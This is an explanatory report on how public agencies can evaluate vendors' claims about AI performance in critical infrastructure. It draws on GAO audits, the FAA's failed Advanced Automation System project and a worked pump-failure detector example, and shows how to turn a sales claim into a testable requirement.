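# How public agencies should judge vendor claims about AI capability in critical infrastructure

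## What a capability claim is and who has to judge it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as electricity grids, waterworks, hospitals, railways and air traffic control. Public agencies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) for these systems, approve it or supervise its use, and they learn most of what they know about it from the companies that sell it. A capability claim is a vendor's statement that its system can do a stated task, to a stated standard, under stated or implied conditions. An overstated claim goes beyond the evidence for it, whether because of deceit, optimism or testing under easier conditions than the system will meet in service.

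The usual definition of critical infrastructure in American law dates from 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that it covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates their protection, and its *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists sixteen sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services, healthcare, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water and wastewater. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covers eleven sectors: energy, transport,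 banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

### The parties

The vendor knows the system best, because its staff chose the training data, ran the tests and know which results they left out of the marketing material. It also has the most to gain from a favourable judgment.

The buying agency has the most power over the vendor, at least until it signs the contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that the cities lost much of this power. Cities had to sign contracts before they could try systems behind a paywall. Free and cheap tools escaped review because they cost less than the threshold for a formal purchase. One city that struggled to reach its vendor discovered that the contract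 entitled it to five support calls. In some cities, the employees who reviewed AI had no authority over the purchase, and systems that fell short went ahead anyway.

Private operators own and run much American infrastructure. They buy systems outside public procurement rules, and a public agency may see only what they choose to share or have to file. Where the law requires official approval to use a system, as with many medical devices, a regulator has a role. It has no contract to enforce, so its main power is to withhold approval or attach conditions. Much federal infrastructure work carries no such power, and CISA and its partner agencies run voluntary partnerships with companies. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security directed federal bodies to pass most of their risk-management work in this field to the states. Some states had already told federal auditors that they lacked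 the expertise to model how complex infrastructure fails, so they are poorly suited to judging more of these claims.

Auditors examine purchases after the fact, so their findings can help later buyers but seldom the buyer who signed the contract. The main auditor in the United States is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, with contracts and agreements dating back to 2018.

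One organisation can fill several of these roles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) buys the systems its own controllers use to direct air traffic, and it also regulates the airlines.

### Four statements in one sales sheet

A hypothetical water utility runs 200 pumps, and about 20 of them develop a serious fault each year. Fitters inspect every pump once a month, and a simple alarm sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit. A vendor offers software that reads the pumps' sensors and labels each pump healthy or failing once a day. The sales sheet describes it as "99% accurate". CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance for plant operators that eight other agencies also signed, includes early detection of equipment trouble among the typical uses of AI in a plant.

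A manager who reads that sheet may come away believing four separate things:

1. The software performs the function: it can tell a failing pump from a healthy one.
2. It does so at a measured rate, and that rate is 99%.
3. It will keep up that rate in service, on this utility's pumps, year after year.
4. The utility will be better off for having it.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. One city that Johnson and colleagues studied used a gunshot detector whose vendor neither shared performance evaluations nor offered guidance on how to carry them out. The city had the detection function but no performance rate until its staff devised their own measures.

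A correct rate may not hold in other places or at later times. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to identify damaged buildings in aerial images after disasters. Its officials told GAO that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and that they expected accuracy problems on images from regions not in the training data. Accuracy can also fall over time. CISA warns of drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when a model receives data unlike its training data. A change in the production process can be enough to cause drift, and at the utility, a new make of pump or a dry summer might cause it too.

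A tool may keep performing well and still bring no benefit. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid for software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It retired the tool in January 2023, before full use, because officials judged that it did not improve on the department's existing tools by enough to justify the extra cost. They based the decision on a comparison with the baseline, which is what the present system or staff already achieve. Similarly, a pump detector could hold its 99% for a decade and be of no use to a utility whose fitters already find the same faults in time.

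The utility, then, has a number and very little else. Before it can judge the offer it would have to find out:

- what the vendor counted as a fault, and how long before a breakdown the warning had to come;
- whether 99% is the share of all verdicts that were right, the share of faults that the software caught, or the share of alarms that were real;
- whose pumps supplied the test data, how many faults those data contained, and whether the faults arose in service or on a workshop bench;
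- whether the software had already learned from the same recordings;
- what happens when a sensor fails or sends nonsense;
- how many of the 20 yearly faults the fitters and the old alarm catch now;
- whether the version on sale is the version that the vendor tested.

The second item matters because faults are so rare that a detector with a high overall score can still raise mostly false alarms.

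### Four kinds of overstatement

An overstated claim can fail at different points, and a buyer needs different evidence to catch each failure.

| Kind of overstatement | What it might look like at the utility | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The function does not exist | The sheet promises a warning two weeks ahead, but the product only flags pumps that are already failing | A run on the utility's own past recordings |
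| Nobody has tested the function | The 99% is a design target | A request for the full test report |
| The claim holds only under easier conditions | Technicians staged the faults on a bench, with new sensors | A test on working pumps with their ageing sensors |
| The claim is true but of no use to the buyer | The software finds only faults that the old alarm finds too | A comparison with the baseline |

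Outsiders can find it hard to tell an untested claim from one that the vendor tested but prefers not to document. One IT director in the study of cities asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance and was told it was "proprietary". That answer was not acceptable under her city's policy, and she declined to buy. Elsewhere, a team bought an AI chatbot without raising the risk of false information with the vendor.

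Easier conditions do no harm if the vendor states them. Johnson and colleagues also heard of a drone company that was open about the limits of its autonomous system, and the city wrote its usage rules to keep the drones out of places where accuracy was low. If the company had not disclosed those limits, its claim would have been an overstatement.

Buyers are most likely to accept claims that are of no use to them when they haven't said what they need. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that met no stated requirement. GAO does not call the chatbot useless, but an agency that has set no requirement has no standard for judging whether a feature is useful.

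### Why overstatement rarely needs a lie

Some vendors deceive buyers, though it is hard to know how many. Ordinary commercial habits can also inflate a figure without anyone lying, so a buyer who looks only for lies will miss many inflated claims.

Selecting the best result is one such habit. Suppose the pump vendor's engineers build 20 versions of their software, each right 95% of the time, and test each version on its own batch of 200 recordings. The scores will vary by chance alone. On average, the best of the 20 will make fewer than five mistakes, which is a score between 97% and 98%. The company will want to advertise that version, but its score will overstate its accuracy, even though the engineers measured every score honestly.

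The test conditions then get lost as the figure is passed on. An engineer reports 99% accuracy on a particular set of recordings, and the figure appears in the brochure as "99% accurate". Johnson and colleagues found that vendors measured their systems on their own private datasets because no standard ones existed, so cities could not compare products. They also heard of vendors that left out basic information unless someone asked for it, and city staff often did not know what to ask. Sales representatives did much of the teaching, through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches. A privacy specialist whose office did ask for performance figures could not tell whether they were good.

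Buyers can also make vendors harder to hold to account by not defining requirements clearly. The Defense Department first funded Maven, a project that uses AI to pick out possible targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials told GAO they then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since been adding performance requirements ahead of follow-on contracts.

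### Why AI is harder to judge than ordinary software

Even conventional software projects are difficult. The FAA's Advanced Automation System, a project to replace air traffic control computers, wasted about $1.5 billion before the agency restructured it in 1994. Infrastructure engineers have long used statistical models to make predictions from data, but machine learning adds three difficulties.

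In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, such as the vibration level that triggers an alarm, and a reviewer can read them. A machine-learning system works out its own rules from examples, and CISA notes that the reasoning behind its decisions may be difficult to understand, which makes errors harder to diagnose and the system harder to audit. Johnson and colleagues found that the cities' usual software reviews did not address this problem. Reviewers checked security, ease of use and compatibility, but they tended to assume that software was "programmed correctly" for its purpose and did not typically ask whether the data in service would resemble the training data.

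No complete specification exists either. Nobody can write out every pattern of vibration that a failing pump might produce, and a utility that could do so would have little need for a system that learns. The software therefore has to be tested on samples, and the evidence covers only the conditions sampled. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out plans at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system whose operators watch for conditions "outside verified regions of validity", that is, beyond the range in which someone has checked that it works. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined universal tests do not yet exist because AI services are too varied and complex. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also usually build in some randomness, so the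 same question can get different answers and one good answer proves little.

Finally, the vendor can change the model after the test. Agencies often buy AI as a continuing service, and developers update their models frequently. A utility might test its pump detector in March and be relying on a different model with the same name by June. Some cities found new AI features in software they already had under contract, and a few vendors refused to let them opt out.

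### Two ways to be wrong

If the utility buys a detector that fails, it pays for the software, sends crews out to healthy pumps, and may come to trust the system enough to overlook a real fault. CISA adds that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

An agency can also refuse a detector that works and go on losing pumps it could have saved. This mistake leaves less evidence. GAO drew its sample from AI that agencies had bought, so the sample could not include a good tool that an agency had turned away.

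As AI improves, agencies lose more by automatically disbelieving claims about what it can do, and AI is improving quickly. GAO's 2026 account describes a shift from models that classify and predict to models that also produce text, images, audio and video, with practical uses across government. Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, though rising use is only indirect evidence of rising ability. GSA measures ability more directly by running leading models through the same performance tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify prices that are often much higher.

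Delay in buying a tool can have the same effect as rejecting it. Senior VA officials told GAO that a conventional contract may take two years to award, by which time, in their view, an agency is no longer buying innovation. An agency that judged a tool two years ago, favorably or not, knows little about the version on sale today.

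## How the Advanced Automation System failed

In December 1981 the FAA published a modernisation plan to replace most of the computers, screens and software that its controllers used to direct aircraft across the United States. Two years later it estimated that the centrepiece, the Advanced Automation System, would cost $2.5 billion and be complete in 1996. The FAA overstated its need for the new system before any vendor made a claim. Part of its case was that the existing equipment could not handle the traffic expected after the late 1980s. But in *Air Traffic Control*, his testimony to Congress for GAO, Mead (1993) reported that the FAA by then expected the same equipment, with upgrades, to cope through 2000 and perhaps longer.

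Controllers work in three kinds of facility. Towers handle aircraft on and near the airport, terminal facilities handle them out to 20 or 30 miles, and en-route centres cover the airspace between terminal areas. The FAA meant to merge more than 230 terminal facilities and en-route centres into 23 large sites, and it divided the new system into five segments. *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the Department of Transportation's (DOT's) Office of Inspector General, later estimated what each segment had cost under the main contract and how much of that money the FAA had wasted.

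| Segment | Purpose | Cost, $ million | Wasted, $ million | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item | Link en-route centres to radars and other outside systems | 95.3 | 0 | In use at all en-route centres by 1993 |
| Initial Sector Suite System | New workstations and software for en-route centres | 806.1 | 469.0 | The FAA cut it back in 1994 and renamed it the Display System Replacement |
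| Terminal Advanced Automation System | The same for terminal facilities | 396.6 | 375.7 | The FAA cancelled it in 1994 and later bought another system |
| Tower Control Computer Complex | New workstations for towers | 95.5 | 91.2 | The FAA cut it back in 1994 and dropped it in 1997 |
| Area Control Computer Complex | New central computers and advanced automation | 28.6 | 28.6 | The FAA cancelled it in 1994 |

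Laboratories and other items bring the total to $1.5 billion. The split by segment is an estimate, because the contract put programme management and engineering for all five segments on a single billing line. As a result, almost $700 million was not directly linked to any segment, and the FAA could not easily track the cost of each one during the work.

Most of the promised benefit depended on Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), software that the last segment would deliver. AERA would predict the paths of aircraft and detect conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close together. The FAA planned it in three stages. AERA 1 would look about 20 minutes ahead and show conflicts to the controller, who could then approve more direct routes that saved fuel. AERA 2 would also propose a solution for the controller to accept or refuse. AERA 3 would resolve conflicts and issue instructions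 to pilots automatically. The FAA returned to automated planning much later with SMART, the AI tool it put into use in 2026.

White (1988), in *Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Automation System Investment*, examined the study that justified the purchase. The study estimated the benefits of the FAA's preferred design at $7.3 billion and its costs at $3.8 billion. Passengers' time savings made up $4.2 billion of the benefits, and 71% of the time saved was in amounts under 15 minutes. Two designs without AERA had net benefits of only $140 million and $760 million, and White attributed their lower net benefits largely to the missing AERA functions.

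Yet nobody had shown that controllers could use AERA. The FAA had planned realistic simulations from 1984, but the software needed to run them was late because the agency had underestimated the work. A team of controllers asked for a test of whether the conflict detector would raise so many false alerts that their colleagues would stop using it. The agency had still not run the simulations when it signed the contract in 1988. It judged AERA 1 mature enough to go without them and promised to simulate AERA 2 after the award.

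### Two phases instead of four

Federal guidance at the time recommended that agencies buy large systems in four phases: explore concepts, demonstrate prototypes, develop and test full working models, then order production. The FAA used two phases instead. In the first, IBM and Hughes Aircraft would compete on design, under contracts awarded in August 1984 and worth $246.7 million in total. In the second, the winner would develop, test and produce the system at the same time. This overlap, called concurrency, commits the buyer's money before test results are in.

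In June 1985, GAO, then the General Accounting Office, described what the FAA would know when it picked the winner. Each company would build a mock-up and a limited prototype of the workstation, running demonstration software that displayed selected traffic situations. The prototype would not connect to the FAA's existing software, and performance estimates would come from computer models. Such models can be badly wrong. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1990) cites a Navy submarine project whose communications network at first ran at one-sixth the speed its model had predicted.

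The FAA justified the shorter route by saying that it would put new workstations in service two years earlier and save about $200 million in controllers' time. GAO found that the saving had shrunk because the FAA had expected in 1981 to need 1,800 fewer controllers, but by 1984 expected to need only 800 fewer. At $60,000 a year each, that would save $96 million over two years, on a project that the programme office then priced at $3.2 billion. The FAA had also cancelled the contract for checking the estimate of 800.

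A year later GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1986) asked the FAA to build prototypes of the critical parts and test them under realistic conditions before it signed for full production. The auditors called the existing plan's risks "unacceptably high". They also objected that the FAA would pay a fixed price for untested hardware, which could lead the contractor to charge more to cover its risk, and would reimburse costs for the software, where overruns were more likely. GAO's *Federal Aviation Administration's Acquisition of the Advanced Automation System* (1987) judged that a revised plan still lacked adequate prototype tests before the award.

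The design contest also left the design unsettled. The FAA let both companies, IBM and Hughes, go through major design reviews with incomplete documents and unfinished analysis of the requirements. IBM's analysis left out how the system would process and display flight plans electronically. The agency still awarded IBM a $3.5 billion contract in July 1988. Hughes's protest stopped work in August, and IBM resumed in November after a federal appeals board upheld the award.

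### What the cost figures cover

Accounts of the project give very different costs, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 1983 | The FAA's first estimate for the whole project |
| $3.5 billion | July 1988 | IBM's contract alone: $1.6 billion of basic work and $1.9 billion of options |
| $4.3 billion | 1988 | Contract and supporting work, without $436 million from the FAA's research budget |
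| $4.8 billion | 1988 | The same project with the research money, allowing for rounding |
| $5.1 billion | March 1993 | The project with the research money ($4.7 billion without it) |
| $5.9 billion | Late 1993 | The project without the research money |
| $6.5–7.3 billion | March 1994 | An FAA task force's forecast if the project went on unchanged; its likeliest figure was $6.9 billion |

The last row is the source of the "about $7 billion" in many accounts. The $4.3 billion figure comes from Li (1994), *Advanced Automation System*, another GAO testimony, which compares it with the 1993 figure of $5.9 billion, a rise of 37%. The DOT Office of Inspector General compared the $4.8 billion with the same $5.9 billion, an apparent rise of 23%, but the $4.8 billion includes research money and the $5.9 billion does not.

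By 1994 the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion, and the Inspector General's staff estimated that it had lost $1.5 billion of this and reused the rest. About $1 billion of the loss came from the $1.5 billion paid under the main contract, $277 million from the design contest and $159 million from support contracts. These figures are rough because the FAA never analysed in detail what it had salvaged, and the auditors relied on officials' judgment.

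The loss was probably larger than $1.5 billion. The $2.6 billion came from the FAA's equipment budget, so it excludes research money and the salaries of the agency's own staff. Delays also forced the FAA to start four interim projects to keep old equipment going, at a cost of about $655 million, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1998). Old equipment still failed. According to an August 1995 column in Route Fifty, an old IBM computer had knocked out Chicago's O'Hare airport the month before, and emergency replacements would not arrive until 1997.

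### Ten years of warnings

| Date | Warning | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1984 | GAO: the FAA is committing itself to a design before defining the AERA functions | Congress, FAA | The FAA kept its plan and signed the design contracts in August |
| June 1985 | GAO: the FAA will decide on production without testing the system's performance | Congress, FAA | The FAA relied on design evaluations and competition |
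| July 1986 | GAO: test prototypes under realistic conditions before ordering full production | Secretary of Transportation | The FAA put off large production spending from 1988 to 1991 and cut requirements, for an estimated saving of $632 million |
| April 1987 | GAO: prototype testing before the award is still inadequate | Congress, FAA | The FAA had both companies demonstrate components, as a House committee had directed in March |
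| By April 1988 | An independent estimate: the system could cost $5 billion, about $1.6 billion more than the programme office expected | FAA | The FAA rejected the estimate and signed the contract in July |
| July 1989 | A joint FAA and IBM task force: the en-route software is at least 10 months late after 8 months of work | FAA, IBM | They agreed on a delay of 13 months, then 19 |
| July 1990 | GAO: the new schedule leaves too little time to settle requirements and fix faults | Secretary of Transportation, Congress | The FAA called the 19-month delay realistic |
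| April 1992 | The Volpe Center, a DOT research centre: progress reports do not show how much software remains to be written | Congress, FAA | The FAA added two people to a software branch of three, and in November accepted 14 more months of delay |
| April 1993 | Mead: IBM has run 56 workstations together for short periods, against a requirement of 210 | Congress, FAA | The FAA had put off hardware production and placed a team at IBM |
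| March 1994 | The FAA's own task force: expect $6.9 billion and 20 more months | FAA Administrator | He replaced the senior managers and ordered another review |
| April 1994 | Li: do not accept the en-route system until it meets all critical requirements | Congress, Secretary of Transportation | The FAA restructured the project in June |

The agency responded to most of these, but after 1988 it mostly changed dates, managers and staffing. It did not change the size of the project until 1993.

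### Three seconds a year

The FAA required key parts of the system to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about 3 seconds of downtime a year. The standard for the equipment then in use allowed 2 hours. To meet the new requirement, the software had to monitor itself, detect failures and recover from them without losing any data, while carrying out hundreds of functions within seconds.

IBM chose a very complicated design in response, and some of its problems were still unsolved five years later. If an en-route centre's main computer failed, the workstations would keep running on their own copies of the flight data. When the main computer restarted, its data would no longer match theirs, and the two could not work together. At a hearing in March 1993, IBM acknowledged that it did not know how to solve this, though it was convinced that a solution existed. The FAA also had not decided how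 to keep the system available during software upgrades. The proposed solutions to these problems would have cost an estimated $350 million.

In 1994 the FAA relaxed the limit to 5 minutes a year because it had decided that the original figure was raising the cost unnecessarily. Even 5 minutes was 24 times as strict as the old standard.

Meanwhile the requirements kept changing. In November 1989 about 135 questions about what the en-route system should do were still open, and the FAA was adding new ones. Its managers believed they had to provide the best possible system for more than 20 years ahead, so they asked hundreds of controllers and technicians for opinions. IBM treated the answers as changes to the contract. One long dispute was about how to display an electronic version of flight strips, the slips of paper on which controllers note each aircraft's route and altitude. Another was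 about the colour of the monitors. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991) found that by March 1991 the FAA had modified the contract 63 times and raised its estimated cost by about $242 million. By June 1994 the FAA had made more than 300 modifications.

Over 80% of the FAA's spending on its Advanced Automation System contract with IBM was cost-reimbursable, meaning the government paid the contractor's costs and bore the risk that they would exceed the estimate. When IBM had to rewrite software, the FAA largely paid for it.

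The FAA also did not know clearly how much software existed. IBM developed the en-route software in instalments called "builds", and both sides measured progress by which build IBM was working on. In the summer of 1992 they reported good progress because IBM had reached the last build, although much of the code for the hardest functions was still unwritten. Reaching the last build meant only that work on it had begun, and Congress wanted to know whether the software worked.

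### The signals of early 1994

In 1993 the FAA and IBM agreed on five checkpoints, a series of increasingly difficult informal tests of the en-route workstations. IBM passed the first three on time and the fourth two weeks late. The fourth required 62 consoles to run for 25 hours, and IBM kept them running for 49. Someone who saw only the checkpoint results could reasonably have concluded that the project was recovering.

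But none of the checkpoints was as demanding as the contract, which required 210 consoles to run continuously, with no more than 3 seconds of downtime a year. A 49-hour run can prove very little about whether a system meets that limit. Li compared the checkpoints with two other measures, which looked much worse.

IBM filed a trouble report whenever it found a problem in the software, and almost 2,100 of these reports were open in March 1994. IBM classed about 800 as emergency, critical for testing or high priority, while the FAA's manager for the en-route segment told GAO that only 400 needed fixing before formal tests could start. So a few weeks before the tests, IBM and the FAA were using different standards for "ready".

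The other was software volatility, which measures how much code developers add, change or delete to meet the requirements. It was about 100% for the en-route software, so IBM had rewritten every line once on average. Some rewriting is normal, but with volatility this high so late in the project, passing a checkpoint gave little assurance about the code that would exist a few months later.

The FAA still planned to accept the en-route hardware and software after tests due to end in November 1994. Those tests would not have covered some key functions, including continuous operation during upgrades. The FAA wanted to accept the system in stages because the first site, Seattle, needed extra features, and waiting for them would have delayed it further. Li thought it sensible to build and test in stages but objected to accepting an incomplete system. The FAA's own task force had pointed out that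 the government would find it much harder to hold IBM responsible for performance after formally accepting the system. According to the status notes on GAO's *Advanced Automation System*, the FAA never acted on the advice to wait, because it restructured the project first.

### Ending the contract

IBM sold the division building the system to Loral, a defence electronics company, on 1 March 1994. In June the FAA cancelled the terminal and central-computer segments and cut back the other two unfinished segments. Congress withheld some money, but the FAA made the decision to restructure. Nelson (2024), who analysed the project's costs and benefits at the research organisation MITRE, instead recalls that Congress cancelled it despite favourable results. The successor system used about 40% of the en-route software, although another popular account, *The worst software project failure ever*, claims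 that nobody ever used a line of the code.

The FAA ended the two segments "for convenience", meaning that the government stopped the work without blaming the contractor. It could have tried to terminate for default, on the ground that the contractor had failed to perform. In 1992 it had warned IBM to fix the problems or risk losing the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Upgrade of Air Traffic Control System Stuck in Holding Pattern*. But by 1994 the agency's lawyers expected a slow and costly court case whether or not the FAA won. Many FAA employees, whose testimony would have helped the contractor, also believed that there was no adequate basis for default because the agency had constantly changed the requirements.

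Both sides then gave up their claims against each other over performance up to April 1995, including late delivery and poor quality. The government kept the right to sue over fraud or misrepresentation. By 1998, the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' costs for federal agencies, had issued about 430 reports on the project and disclosed only one possible case of mischarging. That case involved $35 million in excess leasing costs and was still under investigation.

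That record is good evidence against large-scale billing fraud, but the auditors concentrated on costs, estimates and accounting systems, so they had less opportunity to notice an inflated statement about what the software could do. In March 1994 they recommended that the government disapprove IBM's cost-estimating system as unreliable. The same month, the DOT Office of Inspector General asked them whether the contractor had shifted costs from the fixed-price part of the contract to the reimbursable part, and they replied that there was no practical way to prove it. The events in the record can be explained without assuming that anyone lied.

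No FAA employee faced disciplinary action either. Every manager with a substantial role had received a rating of "Fully Successful" or better each year.

### Who blamed what

Auditors broadly agreed on the causes: the plan was too ambitious, the original contract described the work badly, and the FAA oversaw the software poorly and could not settle its requirements. IBM's project officials put more weight on the agency's indecision. They had a good case, since the Volpe Center had also identified unresolved requirements as a serious risk in 1992.

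IBM also blamed the schedule. Its officials told GAO in 1990 that the FAA had set the schedule without letting bidders propose their own, and that IBM had considered it unrealistic but accepted it as a challenge. FAA officials answered that IBM had agreed to the schedule and voiced no doubts at the time, and they named IBM's performance as the main reason for the delay. If both accounts are right, IBM committed to a schedule it did not believe it could meet. In that case, IBM overstated what it could deliver, and the FAA encouraged it to do so by fixing the dates in advance.

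In January 1994 the Clinton administration proposed moving air traffic control to a semi-private corporation. Some supporters of such a corporation blamed the project's trouble on inadequate funding and federal procurement rules. Li rejected both explanations. Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested, and it had withheld money because of the project's problems. For instance, it refused to fund a limited production of consoles because the software was not ready. The rules on bidding and negotiation could not explain delays that began after the contract was signed.

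Congress was more sympathetic to the complaint about rules. In October 1995 it gave the FAA broad relief from federal procurement law, partly so that the agency could buy technology suited to its needs and hire technical specialists. The FAA did lack specialists, as the three-person software branch showed. But the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the project failed because of poor oversight and poor contractor performance, not because the agency followed procurement rules.

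The FAA's next big purchase supports that view, because it ran into familiar software trouble despite relief from the procurement rules. In September 1996 the agency hired Raytheon to build the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) in place of the cancelled terminal segment. It expected to rely mainly on existing software, with 119,000 new lines of code. Mead (1999), in *Air Traffic Control Modernization*, reported that the estimate had reached 370,000 new lines. The full system's start date at its first site had slipped from December 1998 to June 2001, and the FAA had told Congress that it might need $294 million on top of the original $940 million.

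### Would earlier testing have prevented it?

Several assumptions underlie the conclusion, easily drawn from GAO's early reports, that the FAA would have avoided the failure if it had tested sooner. The evidence for some of these assumptions is stronger than for others.

In 1984 the FAA planned to buy the system with little testing, but by the time of the 1988 contract, both companies had demonstrated the workstation and methods of recovering from failures. They had also used models to show that network components could respond fast enough under the heaviest predicted load. The FAA had made full production of workstations conditional on further tests, and GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1988) found that the agency had complied with Congress's direction to obtain more technical information. Because the demonstrations covered components, they could not show whether a complete en-route system would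 run. The condition on production did help, because the FAA held back large hardware orders in 1993 while the software was unstable.

Earlier tests could have addressed only some of the system's problems. A complete prototype running 210 consoles might have revealed the instability, and perhaps the problem with restarting the main computer, years before 1993. It could not have settled the dispute over flight strips, because the FAA had no fixed requirement to test against. Late software also limited testing. The AERA simulations fell through because of it, and by 1990 the FAA and IBM had narrowed or postponed early demonstrations of the en-route system for the same reason.

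The agency would then have had to act on a bad result, and this is the most doubtful assumption. The FAA knew in July 1989, after eight months of work, that the project was in trouble. About $2.0 billion of the project's $2.6 billion equipment budget came in later fiscal years. The FAA had also rejected an independent estimate that put the cost far above its own. A failed test might have been harder to explain away than a delay, but officials who had tolerated two long delays could probably have tolerated a failed test too.

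The last assumption is that a better-tested project would have succeeded. The best evidence for it is the Display System Replacement, the reduced version of the en-route segment. Dillingham (1999) told Congress in *Air Traffic Control* that the FAA had developed the replacement within its cost and schedule estimates. The agency replaced the workstations first, kept paper flight strips, and left new functions, including conflict detection, for later. It also finished operational tests in July 1997, before accepting the equipment for Seattle in January 1998. Under the old plan, it would have accepted the equipment before those tests.

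The comparison makes the new approach look somewhat better than it was. The successor started with a large body of software that the FAA had already paid for, and its schedule was set in 1994. Under the 1988 contract's schedule, the first site was about five years late. Nobody can isolate the effect of the testing, because the FAA also made the task smaller, loosened the reliability requirement and kept the specifications much steadier.

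Earlier testing would most plausibly have saved money on the terminal segment, where the FAA wasted $376 million. IBM was building the terminal software on top of en-route software that was still changing. If the FAA had waited until the en-route system ran at full load, it could have avoided much of the rework. Even there, testing would have solved only part of the problem. In 1993 the agency gave up most of its plan to merge facilities, partly because one disaster at a merged site could have stopped traffic control over a whole region. That decision, which no software test would have prompted, forced a redesign of the terminal segment at an estimated cost of $100 million.

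## Turning a sales claim into a testable requirement

No test could settle the FAA's dispute with IBM over flight strips, and none can settle the claim "99% accurate" either, since it describes no result that would prove it false. A testable requirement does describe one. It has five parts:

- the function, which is the task the system must do;
- the operating conditions, which are the data, workload, environment, users and faults it must cope with;
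- the measure, which is the quantity that testers will count;
- the threshold, which is the value that quantity must reach;
- the baseline, which is what the present system or staff achieve on the same measure.

### The pump detector, part by part

The water utility with 200 pumps and about 20 serious faults a year is an example of how to fill in the parts. All the figures here are hypothetical.

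The software's daily labels are useful to the utility only if they give it enough notice to order parts and repair a pump before it stops. If its planners need a week, the software must warn of a serious fault at least seven days before the pump would stop. The utility also has to define "serious fault" and say who decides. Otherwise, the vendor can defend a disputed alarm by insisting that the pump was failing. One workable rule is that a fault is serious if the pump stops, or if a fitter opens it and finds damage on an agreed list.

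The utility would define the operating conditions as its own 200 pumps, their current sensors (including the old ones), readings with the gaps its network produces, and a full year of weather. The vendor may want exclusions because, for example, its software needs a reading every minute. If the utility learns this before signing, it can count how many pumps the exclusion rules out.

The biggest problem with the 99% figure is the choice of measure. Labeling 200 pumps daily produces 73,000 labels a year. If there are 20 faults a year and each shows up in the readings for ten days before the pump stops, pumps are failing on 200 of those pump-days and healthy on the other 72,800. A program that labeled every pump healthy every day would be right 99.7% of the time and would never warn anybody.

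The vendor might be making a stronger claim, that the software is right on 99% of failing days and on 99% of healthy days. It would then raise 198 correct alarms a year and 728 false ones, so almost four alarms in five would be false. The utility therefore needs to measure both the share of serious faults it learns of in time and the number of visits on which fitters find nothing wrong. The first measure is not enough alone, because a program that called every pump failing would catch every fault.

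The baseline comes from the maintenance records and uses the same definition of a fault. Suppose the fitters and the old alarm together give a week's notice of 12 of every 20 faults, and the alarm causes one pointless visit a month. The utility plans to keep both and add the software, so the software is worth its price only if it catches enough of the eight faults that staff now miss.

The utility can then set the threshold by comparing costs and savings. If a breakdown costs $30,000 more than a planned repair, catching four of those eight faults saves $120,000 a year. If the software costs $60,000 a year and each unnecessary visit costs $500, the utility would break even at ten extra unnecessary visits a month, so it might set the limit at four. If it had accepted "99% accurate" in the better sense and sent a fitter out for each of the 728 false alarms, the visits would have cost $364,000,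 more than the $240,000 saved by preventing all eight breakdowns.

| Part | Sales sheet | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Labels pumps healthy or failing | Warn of a serious fault, as defined, at least seven days before the pump would stop |
| Operating conditions | Not stated | All 200 pumps, present sensors, normal gaps in the data, a full year |
| Measure | "Accurate" | Share of serious faults known in time; extra visits on which fitters find nothing wrong |
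| Threshold | 99% | At least 80% of faults; at most four extra pointless visits a month |
| Baseline | Not stated | 60% of faults and one pointless visit a month without the software |

Most of this work calls for people who know pumps, repair costs and the state of the sensors. Only choosing the measure requires much knowledge of statistics. The vendor may still decline the terms, or say it can promise at most three days' notice. Either way, the utility learns something that wasn't in the brochure, and does so before spending anything.

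### What vendors disclose when an agency simply asks

An agency could try to avoid this work by asking vendors for the missing parts. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, took this approach with its AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. More than 300 public bodies now use the form. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed the 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

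Two of the researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top mark. Twenty-two earned the lowest mark on training data. One of those 22 had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed.

The forms were no better on performance. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no results, although 18 of those named a metric such as accuracy. The other 18 forms gave figures but typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and no vendor reported a test on a public dataset. One of the fuller answers was "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". It gave a measure and a score but no operating conditions or baseline, so a city could not tell whether 90% was good or whether it would see the same rate.

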